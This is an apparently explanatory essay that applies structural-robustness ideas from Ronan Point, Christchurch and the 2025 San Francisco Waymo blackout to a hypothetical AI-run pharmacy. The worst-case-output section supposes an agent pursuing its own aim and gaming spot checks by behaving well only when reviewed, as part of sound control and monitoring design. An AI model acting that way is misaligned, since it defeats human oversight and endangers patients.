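On 16 May 1968, Ivy Hodge struck a match in her kitchen on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block in east London, and set off a gas explosion. It blew out load-bearing concrete panels near one corner of the building. The floors above fell, and their impact brought down that corner all the way to the ground. Hodge survived, but four other people died. Nair estimates in *Progressive Collapse Basics* that the total damage was about 20 times what the explosion did directly.

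Engineers call this a *disproportionate collapse*, because the damage spread far beyond what the initial failure would warrant. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Review of international research on structural robustness and disproportionate collapse* (2011), written by the engineering firm Arup, treats the term as a judgement about the outcome. A collapse that spreads from part to part can still be proportionate if it stops early. A rule against disproportionate collapse therefore has to set a limit on how far the damage may spread.

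In Nair's view, better connections between the walls and floors would probably have kept the collapse at Ronan Point much smaller. Stronger panels would not have prevented the collapse, because the explosion would have blown them out anyway.

### Ties, removals and key elements

Britain's first regulations on progressive collapse, in 1970, covered buildings of five or more storeys. Designers had to assume that any one structural member had failed, and show that the resulting structural failure would spread no further than the storeys immediately above and below. Within each storey, it could cover at most 750 square feet or 15% of the floor area, whichever was less. A member was exempt if it could withstand a pressure of 5 pounds per square inch from any direction. In 1971 the government accepted an alternative proposed by the Institution of Structural Engineers, which was to tie the building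 together.

SteelConstruction.info's *Structural robustness* describes how designers still use all three methods for mid-sized buildings, such as offices and flats of five to fifteen storeys.

*Tying* means connecting beams and columns firmly enough for the surrounding structure to hold up a damaged area. If a column disappears, the two beams that met on top of it can sag and hang like a cable. The European standard sets the pull that each internal horizontal tie must resist:

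T = 0.8 (g + ψq) s L, or 75 kN if that is greater

Here g is the permanent weight of the floor per square metre, q is the weight of people and furniture per square metre, and ψ is the fraction of q to assume during an accident. The ties are s metres apart and L metres long. For ties 8 metres long and 3 metres apart, with g = 4 kN/m², q = 3 kN/m² and ψ = 0.5, T is 0.8 × 5.5 × 3 × 8, or about 106 kN, roughly the weight of 11 tonnes.

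In *notional removal*, the engineer deletes one column on paper, between one floor and the next, and works out how much floor falls, whether the floors above can bridge the gap and whether the floor below can carry the debris. The engineer then restores the column and repeats the calculation for every other column on every storey, one at a time. The area at risk may not exceed 15% of the storey or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, and the collapse may not spread beyond the adjacent storeys. The limit is therefore 75 square metres on a storey of 500, and 100 on a storey of 2,000, where 15% would be 300. The 100 square metres comes from the English guidance as amended in 2013; earlier editions allowed 70.

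If removing a column would make too much of the floor collapse, the designer can make it a *key element*, strong enough to survive a pressure of 34 kN per square metre (the old 5 pounds per square inch). The column must also resist the pressure on anything that stays attached to it. A column 0.3 metres wide and 3 metres high would have to resist about 31 kN alone, but 612 kN if a wall panel 6 metres wide stayed attached.

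Ties and notional removal limit the spread of damage after a support has failed, whereas key elements are meant to prevent the failure. The Department for Communities and Local Government's review describes key elements as a "cliff edge", because damage increases suddenly once the load exceeds what the element can bear.

Notional removal is *threat-independent*: the engineer doesn't need to know what destroyed the column. The analysis is the same whether the cause was a gas leak, a lorry or a builder's mistake. No one can list every cause, but the plans show every column, so an engineer can check them all. The engineer also doesn't need to estimate how often columns fail. Key element design is only partly threat-independent, because the designer doesn't have to name a cause but does have to assume how much force it will exert.

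British rules require more than the removal test for blocks of more than 15 storeys and stadiums for more than 5,000 spectators. These buildings also need a systematic assessment of normal and abnormal hazards, so their designers still have to list the hazards.

### Reactors that must cope without power

Before 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required each nuclear plant to survive for a specified time without alternating-current (AC) power, which runs most of a plant's pumps. But the NRC assumed that the loss would be fairly mild and that, at a site with several reactors, only one would lose power.

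On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami more than 14 metres high disabled most of the power systems at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. A year later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered every US nuclear plant to be able to cope indefinitely without its installed AC power. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned that order into a general rule.

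The current US federal regulation, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* (eCFR), requires operators to plan for "a loss of all ac power" together with the loss of normal access to the ultimate heat sink, usually the river, lake or sea that carries away a reactor's heat. Under those conditions, they must maintain or restore cooling of the reactor core, cooling of the spent fuel and containment of radioactive material, and arrange outside help to keep this going for as long as necessary. The rule doesn't specify a wave height or earthquake strength.

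This part of the rule doesn't cover every cause, however. It concerns natural events outside the plant, and a separate clause deals with explosions and fires that destroy large areas. The backup equipment needs protection only against natural events as severe as those the plant was originally designed for. A higher flood could therefore disable both the installed power supply and the portable pumps meant to make up for its loss. The pharmacy would have the same weakness if it stored its emergency instructions for a network loss on the network itself.

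The NRC dropped a proposal to make drills compulsory and instead covered them in its guidance, which sets an eight-year interval. One commenter had asked for no more than three years, arguing that skills decline between tests. Eight years would be far too long for a pharmacy, whose model and staff may change several times in that time.

Operators may change their arrangements without prior approval if they first show that the plant will still comply. The NRC gives the example of replacing a portable pump with a larger one, which moves more water but burns fuel faster, so it needs refueling more often. Replacing an AI model can involve similar trade-offs, so the pharmacy should repeat its loss tests before any change takes effect.

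The rule was in force in July 2026. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC wanted to overhaul its reactor regulations. The changes it lists include a more graded approach to earthquake design but no repeal of this rule.

### Removing each part of the pharmacy

The two tests that follow apply assumed loss to the pharmacy, and are again inferences from the building and reactor rules.

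The pharmacy first needs a limit on how far a failure can spread, equivalent to the permitted floor area. Suppose that after the loss of any one part, at most 1% of the affected patients or 20 people, whichever is fewer, may miss a dose of a routine medicine. The fixed limit of 20 matters if the business grows, because 1% of 20,000 patients would be 200 people. Urgent patients need a stricter limit, which can differ from part to part.

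Removing the agent shows that the recovery times proposed earlier limit how long a disruption lasts but not how many people it harms. After the permitted three days without it, 4,800 routine requests are waiting. Suppose each patient asked for a renewal with seven days' medicine left, and the pharmacists take the oldest requests first, at 400 a day. They would finish on day 15, as promised, but 2,400 patients would have run out before their turn came.

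If the agent came back after one day, nobody would run out. If it took two days, 400 people would run out, still 20 times the limit. The owner could instead arrange for the five borrowed pharmacists to start on day four, since nine people could clear the backlog in time.

Removing the agent also reveals jobs that nobody remembered it was doing. Suppose it labels each request as urgent or routine. Without it, the pharmacists must read all 2,000 requests to find the 200 urgent ones, which at 20 seconds per request takes about 11 hours of staff time a day. If the request form included the date the patient will run out of medication, ordinary software could sort the queue.

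| Part removed | How the rest copes | Limit on spread |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Pharmacists decide urgent requests first, then the others in order of the date each patient runs out | No urgent patient misses a dose; at most 20 others do |
| Checker | Automatic approval stops, except for a short list of low-risk drugs | No unchecked approval outside the list; missed doses as for the agent |
| Database | The agent refers every case that needs an interaction check, and pharmacists use a copy saved the night before | No approval without a required check; missed doses as for the agent |
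| Network | Staff telephone patients from a list, printed each morning, of those about to run out | At most 2 of the day's 200 urgent patients miss a dose, because staff may fail to reach some; at most 20 others do |
| Pharmacists' queue | The agent and checker continue, and a pharmacist at another firm takes urgent referrals | Every urgent referral gets a decision the same day; at most 20 other patients miss a dose |

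When the checker or the database fails, the result depends on how the software handles a missing response. If it treats the absence of an objection as approval, losing the checker lets all 2,000 decisions through unexamined. The designer has to make approval depend on a positive answer.

The loss of the pharmacists' queue is easy to overlook because the AI would still be working normally. If the checker refers 300 cases a day, about 30 are urgent. Those 30 patients would get no decision, even though the 1,700 cases the checker didn't refer went through normally.

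### Replacing the agent's output with the worst it could do

A broken part that stays in place can do more harm than one that disappears. Kiakojouri, De Biagi and colleagues (2024), in *A conceptual note on the definition of initial failure in progressive collapse*, simulated impacts on a column in a four-storey steel frame. In some simulations, the top of the damaged column moved down further than it would have if the column had been suddenly removed, because a damaged column that is still attached can pass load into the rest of the frame. In others, it moved down less.

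An agent that labels all 2,000 requests "urgent" would also be worse than no agent. The pharmacists would work through a queue in which nine out of ten cases could have waited, and they might not reach a patient who needed insulin that night.

In the second form of assumed loss, the designer assumes that the agent stays in place but produces the most harmful output its permissions allow. The designer first lists everything the agent's account can do, whatever its instructions say, then picks the most harmful of these actions and counts the patients it would reach before something outside the agent stopped it. If there are too many, the designer removes permissions and counts again. As with a missing column, the cause of the failure doesn't matter, so the same calculation covers a bad update, a forged message from an attacker and an agent pursuing some aim of its own.

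Suppose the pharmacy has 60,000 patients on file and the agent's account can edit any record. At worst, the agent could alter all of them, perhaps within minutes, which would exceed any limit on spread. If the account can only read records and decide the day's requests, the agent can make at most 2,000 wrong decisions a day. If ordinary software also restricts it to unchanged doses of fifty common drugs, it can no longer prescribe a lethal dose of something new, but it could still renew a medicine that the patient's doctor has stopped.

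The 30 random checks a day described earlier can limit the remaining harm if the pharmacists spread them through the day. They check one approval in 67, so on average the first bad one they catch will be about the 67th bad one. This average is the same whether the agent spoils every approval or only one in a hundred, because a lower error rate takes longer to discover but does damage more slowly. There is about a 5% chance that they miss all of the first 200 bad approvals. To bring the average down to 20, the pharmacists would have to check 100 approvals a day, a quarter of their capacity.

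The calculation assumes that the checking model catches nothing, because the worst permitted output includes whatever that model would miss. It is valid only if separate software picks the sample after the agent has decided, so that the agent can't behave well only on the cases that a person will see. It counts bad approvals, some of which will have reached patients before anyone finds the first one.

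### What the critics say

The British guidance "lacks a rational basis" for all three of its methods, according to Izzuddin (2022), in *Rational Robustness Assessment and Design of Multi-storey Buildings*. The tie formula illustrates the complaint. When the column between two equal beams disappears, they can hang from their ties only if they sag by

d = wL² / 2T

where w is the load on each metre of beam. In the earlier example w is 16.5 kN per metre, L is 8 metres and T is 106 kN, so d is about 5 metres. The beams would have to hang lower than the floor below. In a real building the stiffness of the beams and the floor slab would also help, but SteelConstruction.info confirms that the European tie rules don't require joints able to rotate any particular distance. It defends them as rules meant to produce buildings that perform adequately, without fully describing the mechanics.

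Izzuddin wants to replace the tie formula but keep column removal as a standard test that doesn't depend on what caused the loss. The test should remove the column suddenly, because the floor then drops and gathers speed before anything stops it. Izzuddin's new tie method doubles the load by default to allow for this. *Guidance on the design for structural robustness* (Andre, Anghileri and colleagues, 2024) includes new proposals for both ties and alternative load paths, as background to a second generation of European standards. For the pharmacy, a sudden loss means stopping the agent in the middle of a busy morning, with some orders half finished. Switching it off on a quiet day is a sensible first trial, but easier to pass.

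The permitted area of collapse is open to a similar criticism. The Department for Communities and Local Government's review observed that the national guidelines had not quantified the likelihood of the events that would cause such collapse, and recommended reconsidering whether the loss of a single element was still the right test, because construction had changed so much. Columns once stood about 6 metres apart in each direction, but grids of 12 by 13.5 metres had become common. One bay of such a grid covers 162 square metres, so losing even one exceeds the limit. The pharmacy's limit of 20 patients would be just as arbitrary, and its owner should expect to revise it. An arbitrary limit is still useful, because an inspector can tell whether a design meets it.

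Nair mainly objects that removing one column at a time ignores how easily each column can fail. In 1995 a truck bomb destroyed or badly damaged three columns of the Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City, and much of the building fell. The columns stood 40 feet apart at ground level. A one-column rule would almost certainly have produced smaller columns 20 feet apart, and Nair thinks the bomb would then have destroyed at least five of them, with much the same result. Better connections and the kind of steel reinforcement used in earthquake zones could have limited the collapse to a strip 60 to 80 feet wide.

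A rule that assumes the loss of a single part can therefore reward the wrong design. If the pharmacy split its agent into ten, each handling 200 requests, removing any one would look harmless. But if all ten ran on the same model, one bad update could disable them together. It could also disable both an agent and its checker if they came from the same supplier. Removing parts one at a time is a minimum test, and designers also have to look for weaknesses that the parts share.

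Kiakojouri and colleagues question whether a collapse must begin with the local loss of one member. A fire can affect a whole storey at once. At the Caprignola bridge in Italy in 2020, horizontal pressure at one end made a hinge seize, and the entire bridge collapsed, although losing a pier would have caused only a partial collapse. They propose extending the standard tests to include removing joints, larger parts and whole storeys, and changing how joints behave. They accept that removing one member is a reasonable test for many threats to framed buildings.

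These additions have plausible counterparts at the pharmacy. The designer could leave the agent and the database intact but suppose the connection between them delivers yesterday's answers. Removing a storey might correspond to losing everything one cloud company supplies. The number of combinations grows quickly, so the designer could test only some of them, and choosing which ones would bring back some of the guesswork that assumed loss was meant to avoid.

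Little direct evidence shows how well the building rules work. Kiakojouri and colleagues point out that extreme events are rare, that researchers seldom document buildings that survive them, and that few studies compare buildings designed for robustness after such an event. They also note that testing a design by removing members suits frames better than shells such as cooling towers, which have no separate members to remove. A language model is like a shell in this way. Its designers can't delete the part that reads weekly doses and check that the rest still works, so when they assume a loss, they have to treat the whole model as one part and test what surrounds it.

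## Ductility: losing function without collapsing

*Ductility* is the capacity to keep carrying load after damage has begun. When a building loses a column, the parts around the gap have to carry more than they were designed to. If they can bend a long way without breaking, the floor sags and people get out; otherwise the floor collapses. Similarly, a ductile AI deployment keeps providing essential service, perhaps more slowly or to fewer people, after something has started to go wrong.

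### Measuring ductility

Engineers measure ductility by pushing a structure sideways and recording two displacements. At the yield displacement, Δy, it stops springing back to its original shape. At the ultimate displacement, Δu, it can no longer hold its load. The ductility is the ratio of the two:

μ = Δu / Δy

A frame that yields at 1 inch of displacement and holds its load until 4 inches has a ductility (μ) of 4. A pane of glass springs back perfectly until it shatters, so its μ is 1.

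A structure needs at least as much ductility as the earthquake demands of it. Park (2003), in *Some Controversial Aspects of the Seismic Design of Reinforced Concrete Building Structures*, calculates that demand by dividing the largest displacement during the design earthquake by the yield displacement, Δy. The simulated frame described earlier yielded at 0.91 inches and reached 4.79 inches, a demand of about 5.3, so a frame with a μ of 4 would have failed. New Zealand's standards at the time let designers assume a ductility factor of 5 or 6 for ductile concrete buildings, 2 or 3 for those of limited ductility, and 1.25 for those meant to respond elastically.

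Ductility allows a designer to provide less strength. Let R be the force a building would have to resist to stay elastic, divided by the force at which it actually yields. Two classical rules give the largest R that a given ductility can support:

R = μ, for flexible buildings

R = √(2μ − 1), for stiffer buildings

The rule for flexible buildings relies on the finding that they move about as far in an earthquake whether or not they yield. If an elastic building would move 4 inches, a similar building that yields will also move about 4 inches. With a μ of 4, it can therefore yield at 1 inch, at a quarter of the force the elastic building would have to withstand.

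Stiffer buildings move further once they yield, so engineers assume instead that the elastic and yielding versions absorb the same energy. Energy is the area under a graph of force against displacement. For the elastic building, this is a triangle of area ½FₑΔₑ. The yielding building's graph follows the same slope up to Δy and then runs flat to Δu, enclosing an area of Fy(Δu − ½Δy). Force is proportional to displacement on the slope, so Fₑ/Fy = Δₑ/Δy = R. Setting the areas equal gives R² = 2μ − 1.

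For a μ of 4, the rules give an R of 4 for a flexible building and √7, or about 2.6, for a stiffer one. A building that needs 2,592 kips of strength to stay elastic, like the one in the earlier example, would need only 648 kips if it were flexible and about 980 if it were stiffer. This reduction disappears in an extremely stiff building, which moves with the ground. Both rules are approximations and assume that the building keeps its strength as it sways back and forth. If a designer reduces the strength without providing the ductility, the building will be weak and brittle.

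Ductility overlaps with strength, robustness and resilience but differs from each. *Strength* is the load a part can take before it yields or breaks, and thick glass can be strong without being ductile. *Robustness*, the aim of the rules written after Ronan Point, means that damage stays in proportion to its cause. Ductile connections help with that, but so does a gap between two halves of a building. *Resilience* also includes recovery. The modern 40-storey tower described earlier was ductile enough to stay standing but would still have closed for nearly a year.

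A *fail-safe* design responds to a fault by stopping in a harmless state, as a train does when its brake pipe loses pressure. It works only if stopping is harmless. At the pharmacy, refusing a renewal protects a patient whose doctor has stopped the medicine, but it endangers one who needs insulin tonight.

### A brittle building in Christchurch

At 12:51 p.m. on 22 February 2011, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck Christchurch, and the six-storey Canterbury Television (CTV) building collapsed. The collapse killed 115 people, well over half of those who died in the earthquake. According to the Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission's *Final Report*, the floors fell on top of one another, leaving most of the people inside no chance of survival.

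The building was only about 25 years old. The Commission found parts of the design codes of the time confusing, but concluded that the design was deficient and should never have received a building permit. The main fault was in the parts that held up the floors. In a building like this, concrete walls resist most of the sideways force while columns carry most of the weight, and the columns must keep carrying it as they move sideways with the floors. Concrete tends to crush and burst under such movement unless closely spaced steel hoops hold it together, which engineers call *confinement*.

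The CTV columns had too little confinement to survive the movement. NBR, a New Zealand business newspaper, reported the Commission's view that the designer had not properly considered how the weight-bearing system would behave in an earthquake. The designer seems to have given no thought to how load would pass through the beam-column joints, which were easy to build but brittle.

A separate government investigation had already attributed the collapse to brittle columns, intense shaking and an asymmetrical layout of walls (Department of Building and Housing, *Experts identify critical factors in CTV collapse*, 2012). Asymmetrical walls make a building twist, which moves some columns further than others. Richard Fenwick, a member of the Commission, later re-examined the collapse with the engineer Derek Bradley. In *Collapse of the Canterbury Television (CTV) Building*, they judge that the columns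 in the south-west corner most likely failed first, and that poor detailing elsewhere then let the collapse spread to every floor. They also found errors in the calculations and construction. They think engineers should check a design against the basic principles of structural behaviour as well as the code, because some of the contradictions and gaps in the 1980s standards remained in 2020.

The Commission recommended that engineers who assess existing buildings trace each *load path*, the route force takes through the structure to the ground, and look for brittle links along it. A single brittle link can make a building lose strength rapidly during an earthquake, even if it was strong enough at the start. The Commission therefore considered the ability to keep deforming without losing strength more important than initial strength.

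The CTV building had already survived a larger but more distant earthquake, of magnitude 7.1, in September 2010. The city council gave it a green sticker, the mark for buildings that had passed a rapid safety check. Later that month David Coatsworth, the only structural engineer to assess it after that earthquake, inspected it by eye. The NZ Herald reported that Coatsworth agreed at the Commission's hearings that the finding could be read as code for "safe to occupy", but said "safe" was a relative word. Coatsworth did not recall anyone asking specifically whether the building was safe.

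An inspector who sees cracks in a column can't tell how far it could still bend, because that depends on the steel inside it. The Commission wanted a stricter procedure for buildings designed between 1976 and the mid-1990s, which would have included this one. If a rapid check found that such a building needed further evaluation, it would stay shut until engineers had studied its plans, even if they had seen no significant damage. The plans would at least have shown how far apart the hoops were.

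A good record can mislead the pharmacy's managers in the same way. Suppose the pharmacists dealt with all 380 cases that reached them on the busiest day so far. That shows the service can handle 380. What would happen at 800 depends on how the queue works, and the managers have to study the design to find out.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis there. Its cars were already programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car would send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and wait for the answer.

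Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above usual, and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

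Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* gives more than 1,500 as the number of stalled robotaxis, but this looks like a count of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

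The failure also affected people who weren't using Waymo. According to the Transportation Authority, the company's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company's representative admitted to a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

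Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. Waymo's explanation is consistent with his view. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages, but it had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet.

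A fallback sized for isolated faults can fail when every unit needs it at once, even if no single unit needs much. As an invented example, suppose 600 self-driving cars are on the road and ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request for help, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, each car sends a request every two hours, which makes five a minute. In a blackout, each car sends one every 20 minutes of driving, which makes 30 a minute. The queue grows until 200 cars are waiting at junctions, for about ten minutes each. The 400 cars still moving then send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the workers can answer.

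Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected whatever the remote workers proposed. Or Waymo might have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests once there were too many, which could make delays much longer than the shortage of staff alone would. Waymo's account confirms that there was a backlog but doesn't show how much of it came from poor sorting.

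Smith also noticed that some of the cars were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car as independent. With a first-come, first-served queue, the remote workers might next answer a car that is still boxed in.

The jams also raise the question of what counts as a safe stop. SAE J3016, the industry's standard for levels of driving automation, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't finish its trip. Smith has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum for how safe that state must be. A system that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition without help belongs in level 4. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith thinks it arguably belongs in level 3, where the system can still depend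 on a person. Stopping may well have been the cautious choice for each car, but it was not harmless when hundreds of cars stopped.

The failure was foreseeable. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote workers and retrieval crews, and in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended scenario planning for emergencies. Waymo had a rule for the unusual event, but it seems to have lacked a limit on how much human help the whole fleet could need at one time.

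### What Waymo and its regulators changed

Waymo changed both how often its cars ask for help and how its staff respond. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they ask for fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now sets off an internal alert so that staff can act sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company also described more training for the people who answer its emergency line and a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

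Reducing the requests addresses the cause of the overload but also removes some human checks. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence that the cars can do without those checks, because the figure doesn't separate crossings a person confirmed from those the cars made alone. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars or to say when the company would increase its capacity. Without that information, outsiders can't calculate how large a surge the service could now handle.

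The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates their emergency provisions to 1 July. The rules followed a long public review, so they weren't simply a response to the blackout. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can close an area to the cars by electronic order, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that the rules set training and licensing standards for remote workers and expand the reporting of immobilised vehicles.

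The 30-second limit is a performance rule that an inspector can test by phone. A useful test would place 31 calls while the remote workers were already busy, because one call at a quiet time would prove little.

The issue came up when Waymo applied to the California Public Utilities Commission to expand its service. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records an objection from San Diego's public transport agency, which cited the blackout and feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. Commission staff ruled that the objection was outside their review because the DMV is responsible for how safely the cars drive, but they asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders, and the staff approved the expansion on 14 August 2026.

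Waymo remained under scrutiny for other reasons. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) mentions traffic jams on 4 July alongside the blackout. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in November, after more recent incidents, the DMV banned the company's cars from state freeways and called them an "imminent hazard".

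### The same overload at the pharmacy

The pharmacy relies on its four pharmacists much as Waymo relied on its remote workers. On an ordinary day the checking model refers 300 cases to them, and they can review 400. Suppose the supplier of the interaction database changes the format of its warnings. The checker can't read them, so it refers every case to a person, as its designers intended. Nobody has approved anything dangerous, and every part is still running. But the pharmacists now receive all 2,000 cases each day, so their backlog grows by 1,600 a day, just as it would if the agent had stopped.

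The pharmacists might try to keep up by hurrying. In an eight-hour day, a pharmacist has nearly five minutes per case with 100 cases, but less than one minute with 500. Renewals would go out on time, but the human check would become a formality, and managers who watched only the length of the queue would not notice a problem. The pharmacy should therefore enforce the limit of 100 cases per person however long the queue gets.

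Changing the order of the queue takes little effort and helps a great deal. If the pharmacists take cases as they arrive, they can handle up to 400 referrals a day. Just above that number, some urgent patient will probably go unanswered, so the service begins to degrade and fails at nearly the same point, a μ of about 1. If software puts urgent requests first, as proposed earlier, the pharmacists can answer all the urgent ones until referrals reach 4,000 a day, a μ of 10. They still review 400 cases a day, much as a yielding frame keeps carrying the same force while it moves further.

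This ratio is an analogy, not an established measure for AI deployments. The rules for R don't apply to it, because they come from the physics of swaying buildings, and nothing suggests that the pharmacy could manage with a tenth of its staff. The ratio also describes only a single day. Waymo's stationary cars stopped sending new requests, but patients keep running out of medicine, so an overload that is harmless at first may be dangerous a week later.

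The pharmacy could gain time by giving low-risk patients a short automatic extension. If a case can't get its normal checks and the patient is on a list drawn up beforehand, ordinary software would supply seven more days of the same medicine at the same dose. Suppose 1,700 of the day's 2,000 patients qualify. Of the other 300, 200 are urgent and 100 need a person for some other reason, such as a recent change of dose. The pharmacists can review all 300 and still have time for 100 of the extended cases.

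The extension only postpones decisions. Each day 1,700 patients receive an extension and the pharmacists decide 100 of those cases, so the backlog still grows by 1,600, but the patients have medicine in the meantime. A three-day fault would produce the same backlog as three days without the agent, which left 2,400 patients without medicine before their turn came. With extensions, nobody would run out, because even those who asked on the first day would have enough to last until the backlog cleared on day 15. If the fault lasted a fourth day, though, about 800 people would run out before the pharmacists reached them.

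The extension also does some harm. If one in 500 of these patients should no longer be taking the medicine, three or four a day will receive another week of it. That is probably tolerable for a hay fever tablet, and a week does less damage than a full three-month renewal. It would not be tolerable for a blood thinner, so blood thinners shouldn't be on the list. Each patient should get only one extension per request, because a series of them would amount to a renewal that nobody had checked. The pharmacy would also need legal authority to supply medicine this way, which it should obtain in advance.

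The list has to work without the AI. If the agent had to identify low-risk patients during a fault, the fault could cause it to list everyone or no one. Software could instead draw up the list each night from fixed criteria that a pharmacist had approved.

### Whether software can yield

Steel yields because its atoms can slip past one another without separating. Software has no such property. One wrong character can stop a program completely, and after an update a language model may get a question wrong that it answered correctly the day before, without any gradual decline. One could object that ductility is therefore the wrong idea to apply to software, which has no yield point and fails abruptly.

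Plain concrete fails abruptly too, and a concrete building is ductile only if its designers put enough steel in the right places. A deployment's intermediate states likewise exist only if somebody designs them. The seven-day extension is one such state, and Waymo added another when it gave its cars a way to recognise a blackout and rely less on human confirmation. In both cases the model could still fail suddenly while the service around it lost function in stages. Designers would also have to choose which function to lose first, and capacity design addresses that choice.

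The analogy is weaker for the trigger. Steel yields in an earthquake on its own, but someone or something has to switch a deployment into its reduced state. Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after the surge in requests.

The pharmacy could make the switch depend on the length of the queue. In an eight-hour day, about 38 cases normally arrive each hour and the pharmacists can review 50. If the checker refers everything, 250 arrive each hour and the queue grows by 200 an hour. A rule that starts extensions once 100 cases are waiting would take effect after half an hour, even if nobody had noticed the database's new format. The pharmacy would have to rehearse the switch, because software that runs only in emergencies may have broken since somebody last used it.

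The objection holds for silent errors, such as a misread weekly dose that the checker also misses. No extra cases reach the pharmacists, so no queue forms. An intermediate state can't help while nobody knows there is a reason to enter it.

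## Capacity design: deciding which part gives way first

A building with both ductile and brittle parts is safe only if the ductile ones yield first. To arrange this, engineers use *capacity design*. They choose in advance which parts will give way, then make all the others strong enough to outlast them. New Zealand's engineers have used it formally for concrete buildings since 1982.

Paulay's *Seismic Design in Reinforced Concrete* (1988) illustrates the idea with a chain in which one link is ductile and weaker than the rest. When someone pulls hard, that link yields and stretches, which limits the force on its neighbours. The designer can therefore "tell the structure what to do" however severe the earthquake, provided the weak link can stretch far enough.

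### Weak beams and strong columns

In a frame, the beams are usually the weak links. If the columns of one storey yield at both top and bottom, that storey can lean over on its own. When the roof of a ten-storey building moves 20 inches sideways and beams yield on every floor, each storey moves about 2 inches relative to the next. If only one storey's columns yield, that storey may have to move nearly the whole 20 inches while still holding up everything above it.

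Columns are also harder to repair than beams. Paulay reports that protecting columns takes slightly more vertical steel but saves on hoops, because columns that don't yield need less confinement. Designers can then spend their money on careful detailing where they expect yielding. In a concrete wall, they let the base yield in bending and make the rest strong enough not to fail first, particularly in shear, where failure is brittle.

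Paulay expresses the required strength as

S_i ≥ ω φ_o S_d

- S_i is the *ideal strength* of the strong link, which engineers calculate from its shape and the specified strength of its materials.
- S_d is the *dependable strength* of the weak link next to it, which is its calculated strength reduced by a safety factor.
- φ_o is the *overstrength factor*. It compares the greatest strength the weak link is likely to reach, as built, with the strength that the code's earthquake load requires of it.
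- ω is the *dynamic magnification factor*. It allows for forces that spread through a moving building less evenly than a calculation with steady forces predicts. For columns it runs from 1.3 to 1.9.

With φ_o = 1.4 and ω = 1.5, the column's strength must be 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1 times the paired beam strength.

Overstrength occurs because steel gets stronger as it stretches, hoops strengthen the concrete inside them, and builders sometimes put in more steel than the calculation required. Paulay gives a beam's likely maximum strength as 125% to 160% of its calculated strength. If the designer counts on only 90% of the calculated strength and the beam reaches 125%, the ratio of actual to assumed strength is 1.25 / 0.9, or about 1.4.

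A beam that turns out stronger than this is dangerous. Suppose the builder uses better steel than the drawings specify, and the beam can reach 200 units instead of 140. With ω = 1.5, the column may now have to resist 300 units, but it can resist only 210. The column yields first, and the building loses its protection. Paulay points out that deliberately making beams stronger also requires stronger columns, which may need stronger foundations, and that the beams will still yield in a large enough earthquake.

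### Limits that trip early

The owner of an AI deployment can also choose what gives way first. Suitable weak links are limits on how fast the agent acts, how much it spends and what it has authority to change. These limits should trip early and cause little harm when tripped. The strong links are backups, logs, and the ability to stop the agent and undo what it has done. This approach is an inference from building practice, not an established method for AI.

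Suppose the pharmacy's staff can reverse 500 renewals a day, by cancelling orders that haven't left the dispensary and phoning patients about the rest. Then no more than 500 should go out before a check, and something outside the agent must enforce that limit. The ordering software could count approved renewals and, after 500, hold any more until a pharmacist has passed a sample of them. The agent's account must not be able to reset the counter.

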